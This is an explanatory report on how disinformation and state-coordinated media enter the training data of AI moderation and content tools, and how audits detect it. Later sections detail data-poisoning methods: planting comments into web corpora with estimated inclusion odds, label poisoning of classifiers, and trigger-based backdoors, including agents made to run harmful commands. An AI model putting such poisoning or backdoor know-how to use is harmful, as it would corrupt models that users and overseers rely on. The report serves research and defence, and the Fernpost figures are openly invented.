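# Disinformation in the training data of AI moderation and content tools: detection, filtering and provenance

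## How disinformation gets into the data that AI tools learn from

Disinformation in training data is false or misleading text that someone spread to deceive people and that ended up among the examples an AI system learns from. It affects moderation tools that judge content, such as classifiers that flag false claims, AI moderators that remove posts, and AI fact-checkers. It also affects tools that write or summarise content for users, such as chatbots and search assistants. Both kinds of tool learn from text written by strangers, in amounts too large for any staff to read, so a falsehood can get in without anyone at the company noticing.

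### Terms

The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that people spread to deceive or to gain money or political advantage, and that may cause public harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm. The operators of Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation operation, build copies of well-known Western news sites and fill them with manipulated articles, according to *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). A reader who believes one of those articles and forwards it to relatives is spreading misinformation.

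A false claim reads the same whether or not its author meant to deceive, and a crawler saves the text but not the motive. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024) says that telling intentional from inadvertent deception is often hard and sometimes impossible. In practice, a team cleaning a dataset has to rely on what it can check, mainly whether a claim is false and who published it.

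State-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, can mislead without stating anything false. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) observe in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that, in covering the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russian outlets stress who holds a territory, while Ukrainian outlets stress whose it is under international law. An article that reported only who holds the territory would pass a fact-check. State ownership alone is not enough to identify such text. Li and colleagues count both the BBC and Russia's RT as state media, but only the BBC is editorially independent. Governments can also shape text through law. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the making of a multilingual language model, notes that Russian-language web pages on some topics lean towards the state's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives.

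Contamination is the presence of disinformation in training data, whether or not anyone aimed it at AI. A Doppelganger article meant for European voters contaminates any dataset that includes it. Data poisoning is deliberate contamination intended to change what a model does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversary who inserts or modifies part of the training data. PISM describes the Pravda network, hundreds of websites that pose as local news portals, as a case of data poisoning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) similarly distinguishes "active poisoning" from "passive contamination", which includes outdated facts and biased sources.

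Some poisoning attacks plant a trigger, a phrase that switches on the behaviour the attacker wants. Early experiments used a meaningless string such as "cf", as Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears, so ordinary tests can miss the problem, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out. Much disinformation works without a trigger, because a campaign that wants its story to reach everyone who asks about a referendum would lose most of that audience if the story appeared only after a particular phrase.

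### How a content tool learns

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. The model learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. This training does not reward truth as such. If thousands of pages assert that two ministers signed a secret treaty, a model that predicts those pages well has learned to complete the sentence with the same claim.

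The first and largest body of text that a model learns from is the pretraining corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages, which developers then reduce to cleaner versions. Few developers publish what went in. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for one of its model families. Those models were pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then trained on 100 billion more chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to help them handle long documents.

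Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit it to a task. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

False text can enter at each of these stages. It can reach the pretraining corpus through propaganda sites, which crawlers visit like any other, or, less obviously, through honest sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can use public discussion sections to place text on pages they do not own, so a list of reputable websites does not fully protect the corpus. Some posted text never reaches the corpus because developers discard much of what crawlers collect, and the same team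 built a method to estimate what gets through.

A corpus can also shift toward government-controlled outlets without anyone adding material to it. Li and colleagues found that in English crawls from late 2024, the number of pages from editorially independent state outlets fell several-fold, probably because those publishers had begun to block crawlers. The number from government-controlled outlets fell far less.

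Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets and usually curated, but outside contractors often supply them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* suggests that attackers could infiltrate those contractors, though it notes that researchers know less about how practical this would be. Model-generated text is another source. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that errors can reinforce themselves when this text is reused for training without provenance, a record of where it came from. PISM also asserts, without evidence, that hostile users can distort a model by feeding it falsehoods in conversation, but a conversation doesn't change the model unless the developer later trains on it.

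Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged. The system fetches documents that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model composes its answer from them. A false page can therefore influence answers the same day it is published, and stop influencing them once it is taken down. When Li and colleagues gave models one country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. An AI fact-checker that searches the web for evidence is exposed in the same way.

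### How a moderation tool learns

A moderation tool learns from examples with labels such as "false claim" or "acceptable". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a simple classifier, this produces what NIST calls a decision boundary, and the tool flags whatever falls on one side of it. Anyone who controls the labels can shift that boundary by changing only the labels and leaving the text as it was. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks of this type.

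Developers usually build moderation tools from existing models. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several that began as general language models. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 model to make Llama Guard, a safety classifier for chatbots, and another team fine-tuned Llama Guard on a content-safety dataset to make Aegis-Guard. Anything Llama 2 learned from the web may therefore persist through both rounds of fine-tuning into Aegis-Guard, whose developers never saw the original training data. These classifiers detect harmful conversation rather than falsehood, but similar inheritance has been found in misinformation detection. Li and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that language models pick up political bias from their training data and carry it into that task.

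*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta by Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), gives the clearest account of how the labels are made. The model receives a post together with the written policy and estimates the probability that the post breaks it. The tool flags the post if the estimate reaches a threshold, which engineers set using a separate batch of examples. Policy staff label a few hundred examples themselves and then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Labels often need several rounds of correction, so collecting a few thousand good ones takes several months.

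Liu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Using fewer examples saves money but leaves less room for labeling errors. Fifteen wrong labels make up 5% of a set of 300, compared with 0.05% of a set of 30,000.

Because expert labels are expensive, platforms have good reason to use the judgements that users and moderators already make. Android Authority reported in 2024 that Reddit's harassment filter is a language model trained on moderators' actions and on content that Reddit's enforcement teams and internal tools removed. Content that an older tool removed by mistake can therefore end up in the new filter's training data.

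Ratings are another such source. On X, users write Community Notes, short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems also write notes and learn from the ratings. Users' flags would help select the posts. They warn that because raters score helpfulness rather than accuracy, a model trained on the ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. This can happen even if nobody tries to manipulate the ratings.

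A text-generating model learns to produce text like its training data, so it may later repeat a false story found there. A detection model needs the same story in its training data, labeled "false claim", to learn what false stories look like.

### Missed falsehoods and flagged truths

Contaminated training data can make a moderation tool let disinformation through, for instance if a campaign's stories were labelled "acceptable". It can also make the tool flag true statements if organised users reported accurate posts as false and the platform used their reports as labels.

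Recall and precision measure these two errors separately. Recall is the share of bad items that a classifier catches, and it falls when the classifier misses disinformation. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad, and it falls when the classifier flags true items. For example, a classifier might check ten posts, four false and six true, and flag three of the false ones and two of the true ones. Its recall would be three out of four, or 75%, and its precision would be three out of five, or 60%. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall but lowers precision. If the classifier flagged all ten posts, its recall would be 100% and its precision 40%.

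Content tools can fail in similar ways to moderation tools. They may repeat a planted story as fact, or cast doubt on a true statement that a campaign has attacked. If their training data includes state-coordinated text, they may also give slanted answers, in which every sentence is correct but only one government's case appears. Testers can count false answers by comparing them with a list of checked facts, but slant is harder to score because testers must first decide what a fair answer would have included.

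### An invented platform

Fernpost is an invented social platform, and so are all its numbers. It runs a classifier that flags false claims in users' posts and an assistant that answers their questions. Both use one language model that Fernpost trained itself. A mid-sized company could plausibly do this, since Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost about $2.75 million.

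| Fernpost's data source | Invented size | Tool it feeds | How false material can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus of crawled web pages | 1 billion pages, about 1 trillion tokens | Both | Propaganda sites, strangers' comments on honest sites, unmarked machine-written text |
| Questions and answers from contractors | 50,000 pairs | Assistant | A careless or hostile contractor |
| Web pages fetched for each question | 5 pages per question | Assistant | A false page that ranks high in the search |
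| Labels from trained reviewers | 4,000 | Classifier | Honest error, or a reviewer's reliance on a bad source |
| Labels from user reports | 30,000 | Classifier | Organised false reporting |
| Labels from ratings of users' notes | 6,000 | Classifier | Coordinated rating, or notes that persuade and are wrong |

Nine in ten of the classifier's 40,000 labels therefore come from people whom Fernpost does not employ.

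In this invented example, Fernpost users publish 200,000 posts containing a checkable claim on an ordinary day, and 4,000 of those claims are false. With the 75% recall and 60% precision from the ten-post example, the classifier catches 3,000 false posts, misses 1,000, and flags 2,000 true ones by mistake. It is wrong about only 1.5% of all posts, but this is a poor measure of how well it detects false ones, because nearly all posts are true. The rarity of false posts also makes high precision hard to maintain. In the ten-post example, the classifier flagged a third of the true posts. If it did that at Fernpost, it would flag about 65,000 true posts a day, and precision would drop to roughly 4%.

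An attack can also be hard to see in an average. Suppose 40 of the day's 4,000 false posts concern one referendum, and the classifier normally catches 30 of them. Someone then poisons the training labels so that the classifier misses all 40, which is close to what NIST calls targeted poisoning. Recall on the referendum posts falls from 75% to zero, but recall across the platform falls only from 75% to 74.25%.

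## Finding propaganda already in a training corpus

Nobody can read a billion pages, so an auditor has to search a pretraining corpus for known propaganda, using either a list of websites that publish it or a collection of propaganda texts. An outsider who has only the finished model can instead give it the opening of a known text and see whether it supplies the rest. Researchers who used these methods in 2026 found Russian and Chinese state propaganda in the data that developers draw on, but had more trouble showing how it affects the models.

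### Matching web addresses

Common Crawl has a public index of the pages it captured and when. An auditor can look up the domains of known propaganda outlets and count the captures for each month. The auditor should also open some of the captured files, because a crawler can record an address without getting any of the article. In a finished corpus, the auditor can search for the same domains in the address stored with each document.

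The method depends on a well-maintained list. For the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin news sites that PISM treats as a case of data poisoning, CheckFirst does most of that maintenance. The firm has monitored the network for years. Nelly P. (2026) explains in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* that the sites produce nothing original and copy posts in bulk from Russian state media such as TASS and RIA Novosti, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, and about 18,000 more were appearing each day. The English edition is the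 largest, with 2.4 million articles.

In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of how much of the Pravda network's content had reached Common Crawl. The researchers took addresses from the English site's sitemap, a list of pages that websites provide for crawlers, and looked for them in Common Crawl's archive. The archive held 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to how the site presents its pages to crawlers, and suspects that Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the domain more highly.

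The number of pages has grown, but 40,000 is still very little. One monthly crawl contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in a single crawl, they would be one in 50,000. They are also a small part of what the network published. If the English edition grew in step with the rest, it had about 1.6 million articles at the end of 2025, of which Common Crawl had captured about one in 40. DFRLab nevertheless expects the captured pages to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. That could be right for narrow subjects on which little else exists, but the page count doesn't prove it. Nor does the result DFRLab cites that 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model, because those documents taught the model to react to a trigger.

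DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that, according to Google's threat analysts, spread Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had captured many Glassbridge pages, but the ones DFRLab opened contained no article text. The sites load their articles with a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts. Counting addresses alone would therefore have overstated the amount of Chinese propaganda in the corpus.

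An address search also misses sites that nobody has listed yet and text that has been copied to other sites, which matters for a network that exists to copy content. In March 2025, CheckFirst found that Wikipedia articles in 44 languages linked to the network's sites over 1,900 times, and that 153 Community Notes on X also referred to them. A search by domain would return none of those pages, even those that repeat the claims they link to. Some corpora also lack reliable addresses. In CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset derived from Common Crawl, addresses are missing for about 48 million of the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents, roughly a quarter.

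### Matching word sequences

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched for text instead. Most of the paper's six studies are about Chinese state-coordinated media. For the first, the researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX. Commercial developers don't disclose their corpora, but CulturaX is open, so anyone can repeat the search.

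The project's website describes the method on a page titled *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The researchers began with two sets of reference texts. One contained news articles that team members had previously identified as scripted by the state, and the other contained articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Chinese Communist Party's study app. Software split every document into overlapping runs of five words, so a 12-word sentence gives eight runs. It then used cosine similarity to compare the runs in each CulturaX document with those in the reference texts, and counted the document as a match if the score reached 0.2.

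A similarity threshold of 0.2 can miss an article copied whole into a long page. If each distinct run counts once, and a document with *m* runs shares *k* of them with a reference article of *n* runs, the similarity is *k* / √(*m* × *n*). Two texts of 400 runs each reach 0.2 if they share 80 runs, a fifth of each text. An article of 100 runs copied whole into a page of 2,500 runs also scores 0.2, because √(100 × 2,500) is 500. If the page had more than 2,500 runs, the same copy would score below the threshold.

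About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The researchers note that this is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia and 16 times the share from Baidu. The Wikipedia ratio is large partly because Wikipedia supplies only about 0.04% of the documents. The rates by subject are more informative. Documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions matched far more often, and the rate peaked at 24% for terms connected with the Communist Party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore find state-coordinated text in nearly one in four documents about plenums. An auditor who reported only the 1.64% would miss this, just as anyone who looked only at Fernpost's overall recall would miss the collapse on referendum posts.

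Word matching finds text wherever it has ended up, including on sites that no list contains, but it doesn't reveal how the text got there. A match may be a newspaper reprinting the state's script, a blog copying it, or a critic quoting it at length to attack it. Two reporters covering the same congress can also match without copying each other, because both will reproduce long official titles. Paraphrase quickly defeats the method, since changing one word in the middle of a sentence breaks the five runs that contain it, and a translation shares no runs with the original. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* notes that Waight and colleagues call their measure of state-coordinated media "not perfect".

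### Asking a model to complete a passage

Outsiders can't search the training corpus of most commercial models, but they can check it indirectly with a completion test. The tester picks a passage distinctive enough that nobody would guess how it continues, gives the model the beginning, and compares the model's continuation with the real one. If the two match closely, the training data probably contains the passage, most likely more than once.

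DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has been through pretraining but not the fine-tuning that turns it into a chatbot, and fine-tuning can hide what a model memorised. The researchers gave Llama the first sentence of a January 2023 RT article that promoted a Kremlin falsehood about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the article almost word for word. DFRLab thinks this is probably because Common Crawl had captured the article at least 17 times in 2023.

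This is good evidence that Llama trained on the article's text, but weaker evidence about where the text came from, because other sites copy RT. The same doubt applies to a press release that Llama also reproduced nearly verbatim, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertised a documentary about the Iraq war, timed for an American summit on democracy in 2023. DFRLab presents this as a sign that Glassbridge material reached the training data, since Glassbridge sites host press releases in a form that crawlers can read. But DFRLab credits its own copy of the release to PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama could have learned it from another source.

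The test on Doppelganger gave the opposite result. Common Crawl captured nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News, one of the operation's sites, during 2023, yet DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of it. DFRLab rightly concludes that being in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee being in the training data. Meta removes duplicates and filters for quality before training, which may have excluded the Doppelganger pages. But a model can learn from an article seen only once in training without being able to reproduce it, so the pages may also have been in the training data without the completion test detecting them.

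DFRLab acknowledges the limits of its choice of model. Few base models of that size are public, and this one's training data ends in December 2023, which puts it about two generations behind the leading systems of early 2026. Most Pravda articles were published after the cutoff. The audit therefore shows Pravda articles in the crawl and an RT article in a model, but no Pravda article in any model. DFRLab's statement that "LLM training data has already been compromised" does not distinguish between these findings.

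Waight and colleagues used the completion test to measure memorisation. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the project's site, they used a statistical procedure to choose 2,000 distinctive phrases, half from state-coordinated media and half, as a control, from general web text in CulturaX. They gave each commercial model the first half of a phrase to continue, then counted the single-character changes needed to turn its ending into the real one and divided by length. They recorded the phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so a 20-character ending could differ by seven changes and still count. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, which was at least as high as their rate on general web phrases.

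The control phrases show how often a model succeeds on ordinary text, but the comparison isn't conclusive. Official Chinese prose is full of set formulas, so a model that has learned the style might finish an official sentence more easily than a blogger's, even if it never saw that sentence. Even then, it would have had to learn the style from somewhere.

The team later repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found higher rates of memorisation. Some of that rise could come from the method, because the newer models could write answers up to four times as long and the revised scoring uses the best match anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer has more chances to match. Comparing state-coordinated and general phrases within a single model is more reliable, since these changes apply to both kinds of phrase.

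### Whether the text changes what models write

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model that anyone can download and modify, separately on three collections of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general web text from CulturaX. They then put political questions to each version and to a baseline without the extra pretraining, and compared the answers in pairs. If the extra documents had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer half the time.

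*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer in roughly 80% of comparisons when asked about China in Chinese. Other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest. Answers to questions in other languages also became more pro-government, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with the training text.

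*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority, gives an example. Before the extra pretraining, the model answered a question in Chinese about whether China is an autocracy by saying that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. Afterward, it answered that China is not an autocracy but a democracy.

The same article warns that a model is more easily influenced by documents it was trained on recently. In this experiment, the state-coordinated documents came last and were not mixed with others. In ordinary pretraining they would be scattered among billions of other documents, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a commercial model. The experiment does establish the direction of the effect, and it is the only one of the six studies to do so experimentally.

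The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they checked whether these models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, as the experiment had led them to expect. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. On prompts unrelated to China, their ratings were no different from chance.

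For larger comparisons, the team used language models as judges. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese answer was the more favourable one 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In the main analysis, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, so each also graded its own answers. The human raters' figure for GPT-3.5 is close to the automated one, which is some reassurance. The lean also appeared with questions that real people had put to chatbots or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, so it doesn't depend on the researchers' wording.

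The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language, so that the language could stand in for the national media. It used 6,051 prompts in all, asking about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the local language. The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured the government. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the languages, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

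### Language and culture as a rival explanation

All of this could perhaps happen without state media. People may write more respectfully about leaders in some languages than in others, and the public in some countries may think better of its government. A model trained on honest writing from those countries would then give warmer answers in their languages.

Some of the evidence counts against this. If Chinese prompts just made GPT-3.5 more polite, the raters should have seen it on other subjects too, and they didn't. The Llama experiment is better evidence, because all three collections were in Chinese. General web text made the model somewhat more favourable, so some of the lean may well come from language or culture, or from the state-coordinated text mixed into CulturaX. But state news moved the answers further than general text did, and scripted news moved them furthest. An effect of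 language alone would have been the same for all three. Scripted news is presumably more political than the average web page, which could explain part of the gap between scripted news and general text, but this is a less convincing explanation of the gap between scripted news and other state news.

Separating the presence of propaganda from the absence of criticism is harder. Where a government forbids critical reporting, the web in that language contains less of it, and a model trained on what remains may lean towards the government even if the corpus contains no state-coordinated articles. Waight and colleagues reasonably include this in what they mean by state media control. The distinction matters for cleaning a corpus, because deleting the 3.1 million matched documents would not supply the articles that nobody was allowed to publish.

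The authors describe the result of the 37-country comparison as correlational, and a correlation with press freedom can't rule out other explanations. Good Authority names Turkmenistan among the countries with closed media, but there is also little Turkmen text on the web, so models are likely to be worse at the language. Their answers in Turkmen could then be vaguer than in English and seem more favorable to the government for that reason. Developers may also do less fine-tuning in small languages.

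The researchers say that no single study of theirs proves the claim and that their case rests on all of them together. That seems fair. The experiment shows that state-coordinated text can shift a model's answers, the corpus search and completion tests show that commercial models had access to such text and probably trained on it, and the audits find the lean where one would expect it. Nobody yet knows how much of a commercial model's lean comes from the state-coordinated documents. Finding out would require pretraining two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in those documents.

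### Newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time Nature published the paper, the companies had retired most of the models in it. So the team reran the audits on models that were current in early 2026. *Model Audit* tests nine of them, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, with 828 questions about six countries. It uses a panel of six AI judges instead of having a model grade itself. All nine models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* also finds the earlier pattern across the 37 countries.

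In the reruns, unlike the original, the team drops a question if the model refuses to answer it in either language. This could matter because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the 37-country audit, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so different models' scores are based on rather different sets of questions. Models presumably refuse the most delicate questions most often, and a slant would matter most on those.

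Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also understate a slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were already strongly favourable, so its Chinese answers had little room to go further and were the more favourable ones only 59% of the time. *Cross-Model Audit* instead compared models with each other in the same language and put all the results on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages. Its odds of giving the more pro-China answer than an average model were about 40 to one, which means it would do so in about 98% of comparisons.

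An auditor who tested only the gap between languages would have rated the most slanted model as one of the least slanted. Neither comparison reveals where the slant came from. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its model's answers would look the same whether it learned them from the web or from the company's fine-tuning.

### Slanted text is not always false

State-coordinated text can be slanted and still accurate, as with the Russian and Ukrainian reports on who holds a territory. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeats China's official description of its political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". Many people would dispute that description, but a fact-checker couldn't refute it the way they could refute the biolabs story. The Pravda network also copies from news agencies such as TASS, which report real events as well as invented ones.

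The 3.1 million matched documents are not all false, and Waight and colleagues don't claim they are. They measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were true. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, measured accuracy when it tested chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten provably false claims.

After matching, an audit for disinformation therefore needs someone to read a sample of the matches and check their claims. If a team labelled every match "false claim" instead, its classifier would learn to flag true statements written in an official style, and precision would fall. It would also be a mistake to keep every match because most of the claims checked were true. That may be harmless for the classifier, but the assistant would learn one government's account of its own politics. A sensible audit reports separately how much text comes from state-coordinated sources and how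 much is false.

In the Fernpost example, again with invented figures, the team searches its corpus of 1 billion pages by address and finds 20,000 pages from known propaganda sites. Word matching against a collection of propaganda texts raises the total to 300,000. Reviewers check a random 400 of these and find false claims in 60, or 15%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so roughly 35,000 to 55,000 of the 300,000 pages contain something false. The rest are slanted, accurate or matched by accident.

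The team also wants to know how much disinformation the search missed among the 999.7 million pages that matched nothing. Suppose reviewers check 400 of those pages at random and find no disinformation. If the true rate were 0.75%, a sample of 400 would still contain none about one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence the team can only say that the rate is below 0.75%. That allows for up to 7.5 million contaminated pages, far more than the search found. To bring the limit down to 45,000 pages, about the number of false pages among the matches, reviewers would have to read about 67,000 random pages without finding any disinformation.

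## How much planted text reaches a model and how much changes it

The audits of Common Crawl and CulturaX counted propaganda already in those datasets. A team defending a corpus also needs to know how likely a newly planted page is to get in, and how many such pages it takes to change what a model writes. Researchers have estimated the odds of getting in for one route, comments posted on other people's websites. They have measured the effect on models by training them on data with known amounts of planted text, but their results conflict on whether the effect depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the data.

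### From a web page to the corpus

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a finished training corpus, as a product of three other probabilities:

P(included) = P(an outsider can place the text) × P(the text survives extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

In the extraction step, software strips menus, code and layout from a captured page and keeps the plain text. Each factor covers only the pages that passed the previous step.

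For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment section on 3.4% of them. For the second, they used saved copies of pages rather than live sites. They replaced the existing comments with their own text (questions and answers averaging 37.5 words), then ran an extraction program that developers of open corpora use. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

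For the third, they applied the filters behind Dolma 3, the corpus for the Olmo 3 models. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together that is 5.5%, so the full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

At those odds, someone who wanted 250 planted documents in the finished corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because 96.6% of pages have no comment section. On the rest, the chance of inclusion is about 4%, so 250 documents would take some 6,300 successful posts. The 6,300 figure is more relevant to defenders because moderators and spam filters would have to miss that many comments.

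The success rate per attempt to plant text in Common Crawl is 0.13%. To plant text in 0.13% of its documents, an attacker would therefore have to try every page, and a single monthly crawl has about 2 billion. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%.

The same method shows that advertising is a poor route for planting text, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of websites. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks fill the slots with a script after the page opens, so Common Crawl misses them, as it missed the Glassbridge articles. Loading 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts hardly helped. About three-quarters of the slots then held a separate embedded page, whose text is not accessible from the surrounding page.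 The few slots with readable text contained Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, not advertisers' text. The researchers did not test sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes like any other text.

The estimate for comments could be too high for several reasons. Many comment sections require an account. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, fewer than a quarter had forms that accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would take more than 800,000 attempts. The simulation also has no moderators or spam filters. It assumes a crawler visits after the comment goes up and the developer trains on every page that passes its data filters, though it may use only a sample.

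The estimate could also be too low. A real campaign would choose its sites rather than pick them at random, and crawlers return to popular pages, which gives a comment several chances to be collected. Commercial crawlers that run scripts may pick up comments that Common Crawl misses. A developer who wanted all languages would drop the English filter, which removes about 60% of the pages that reach it. Better writing seems to help an attacker little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed, and their survival rate did not rise significantly. That makes sense if filtering depends mostly on the rest of the page.

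A propaganda network that runs its own websites can always place its text, so the first factor is one. DFRLab's figures imply that Common Crawl captured about one in 40 of the Pravda network's English articles. The number that would pass a developer's filters is unknown. If they passed at the same rate as the comment pages, about 2,200 of the 40,000 captured articles would remain. Many more might pass because they are full-length news articles, or a blocklist with the network's addresses might remove them all.

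### Where the figure of 250 comes from

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 paper by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the data and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

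Each planted document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and then a string of random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents had much the same effect on the smallest model as on the 13-billion-parameter model, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the larger model's, a roughly 20-fold difference.

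Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, and also when fine-tuning models. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. They did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining would survive a chatbot's usual fine-tuning.

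None of these experiments planted a false claim, so 250 documents is not a measured threshold for changing what a model presents as true. An invented trigger appears only in the planted documents, so clean text can't contradict them. The threshold for a false claim is likely to differ because a claim about a referendum, for example, competes with every honest page about that referendum. The 190,000 attempts in the comment estimate would therefore produce a triggered behaviour at best.

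Planting 250 documents is not enough for every triggered behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a harmful command when it meets the trigger. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then fully fine-tuned them on clean data. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the more effective of two kinds of trigger worked at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. With the same share of planted text, the less effective kind worked on about 20% of prompts in one run of the largest model. With only 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, it worked on 1.4%.

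Success rose with model size in all of Hu and colleagues' setups, and they expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. This is an extrapolation, because their largest model is smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model from 2025, and the leading commercial models are far larger than either.

### Planted preferences and false comparisons

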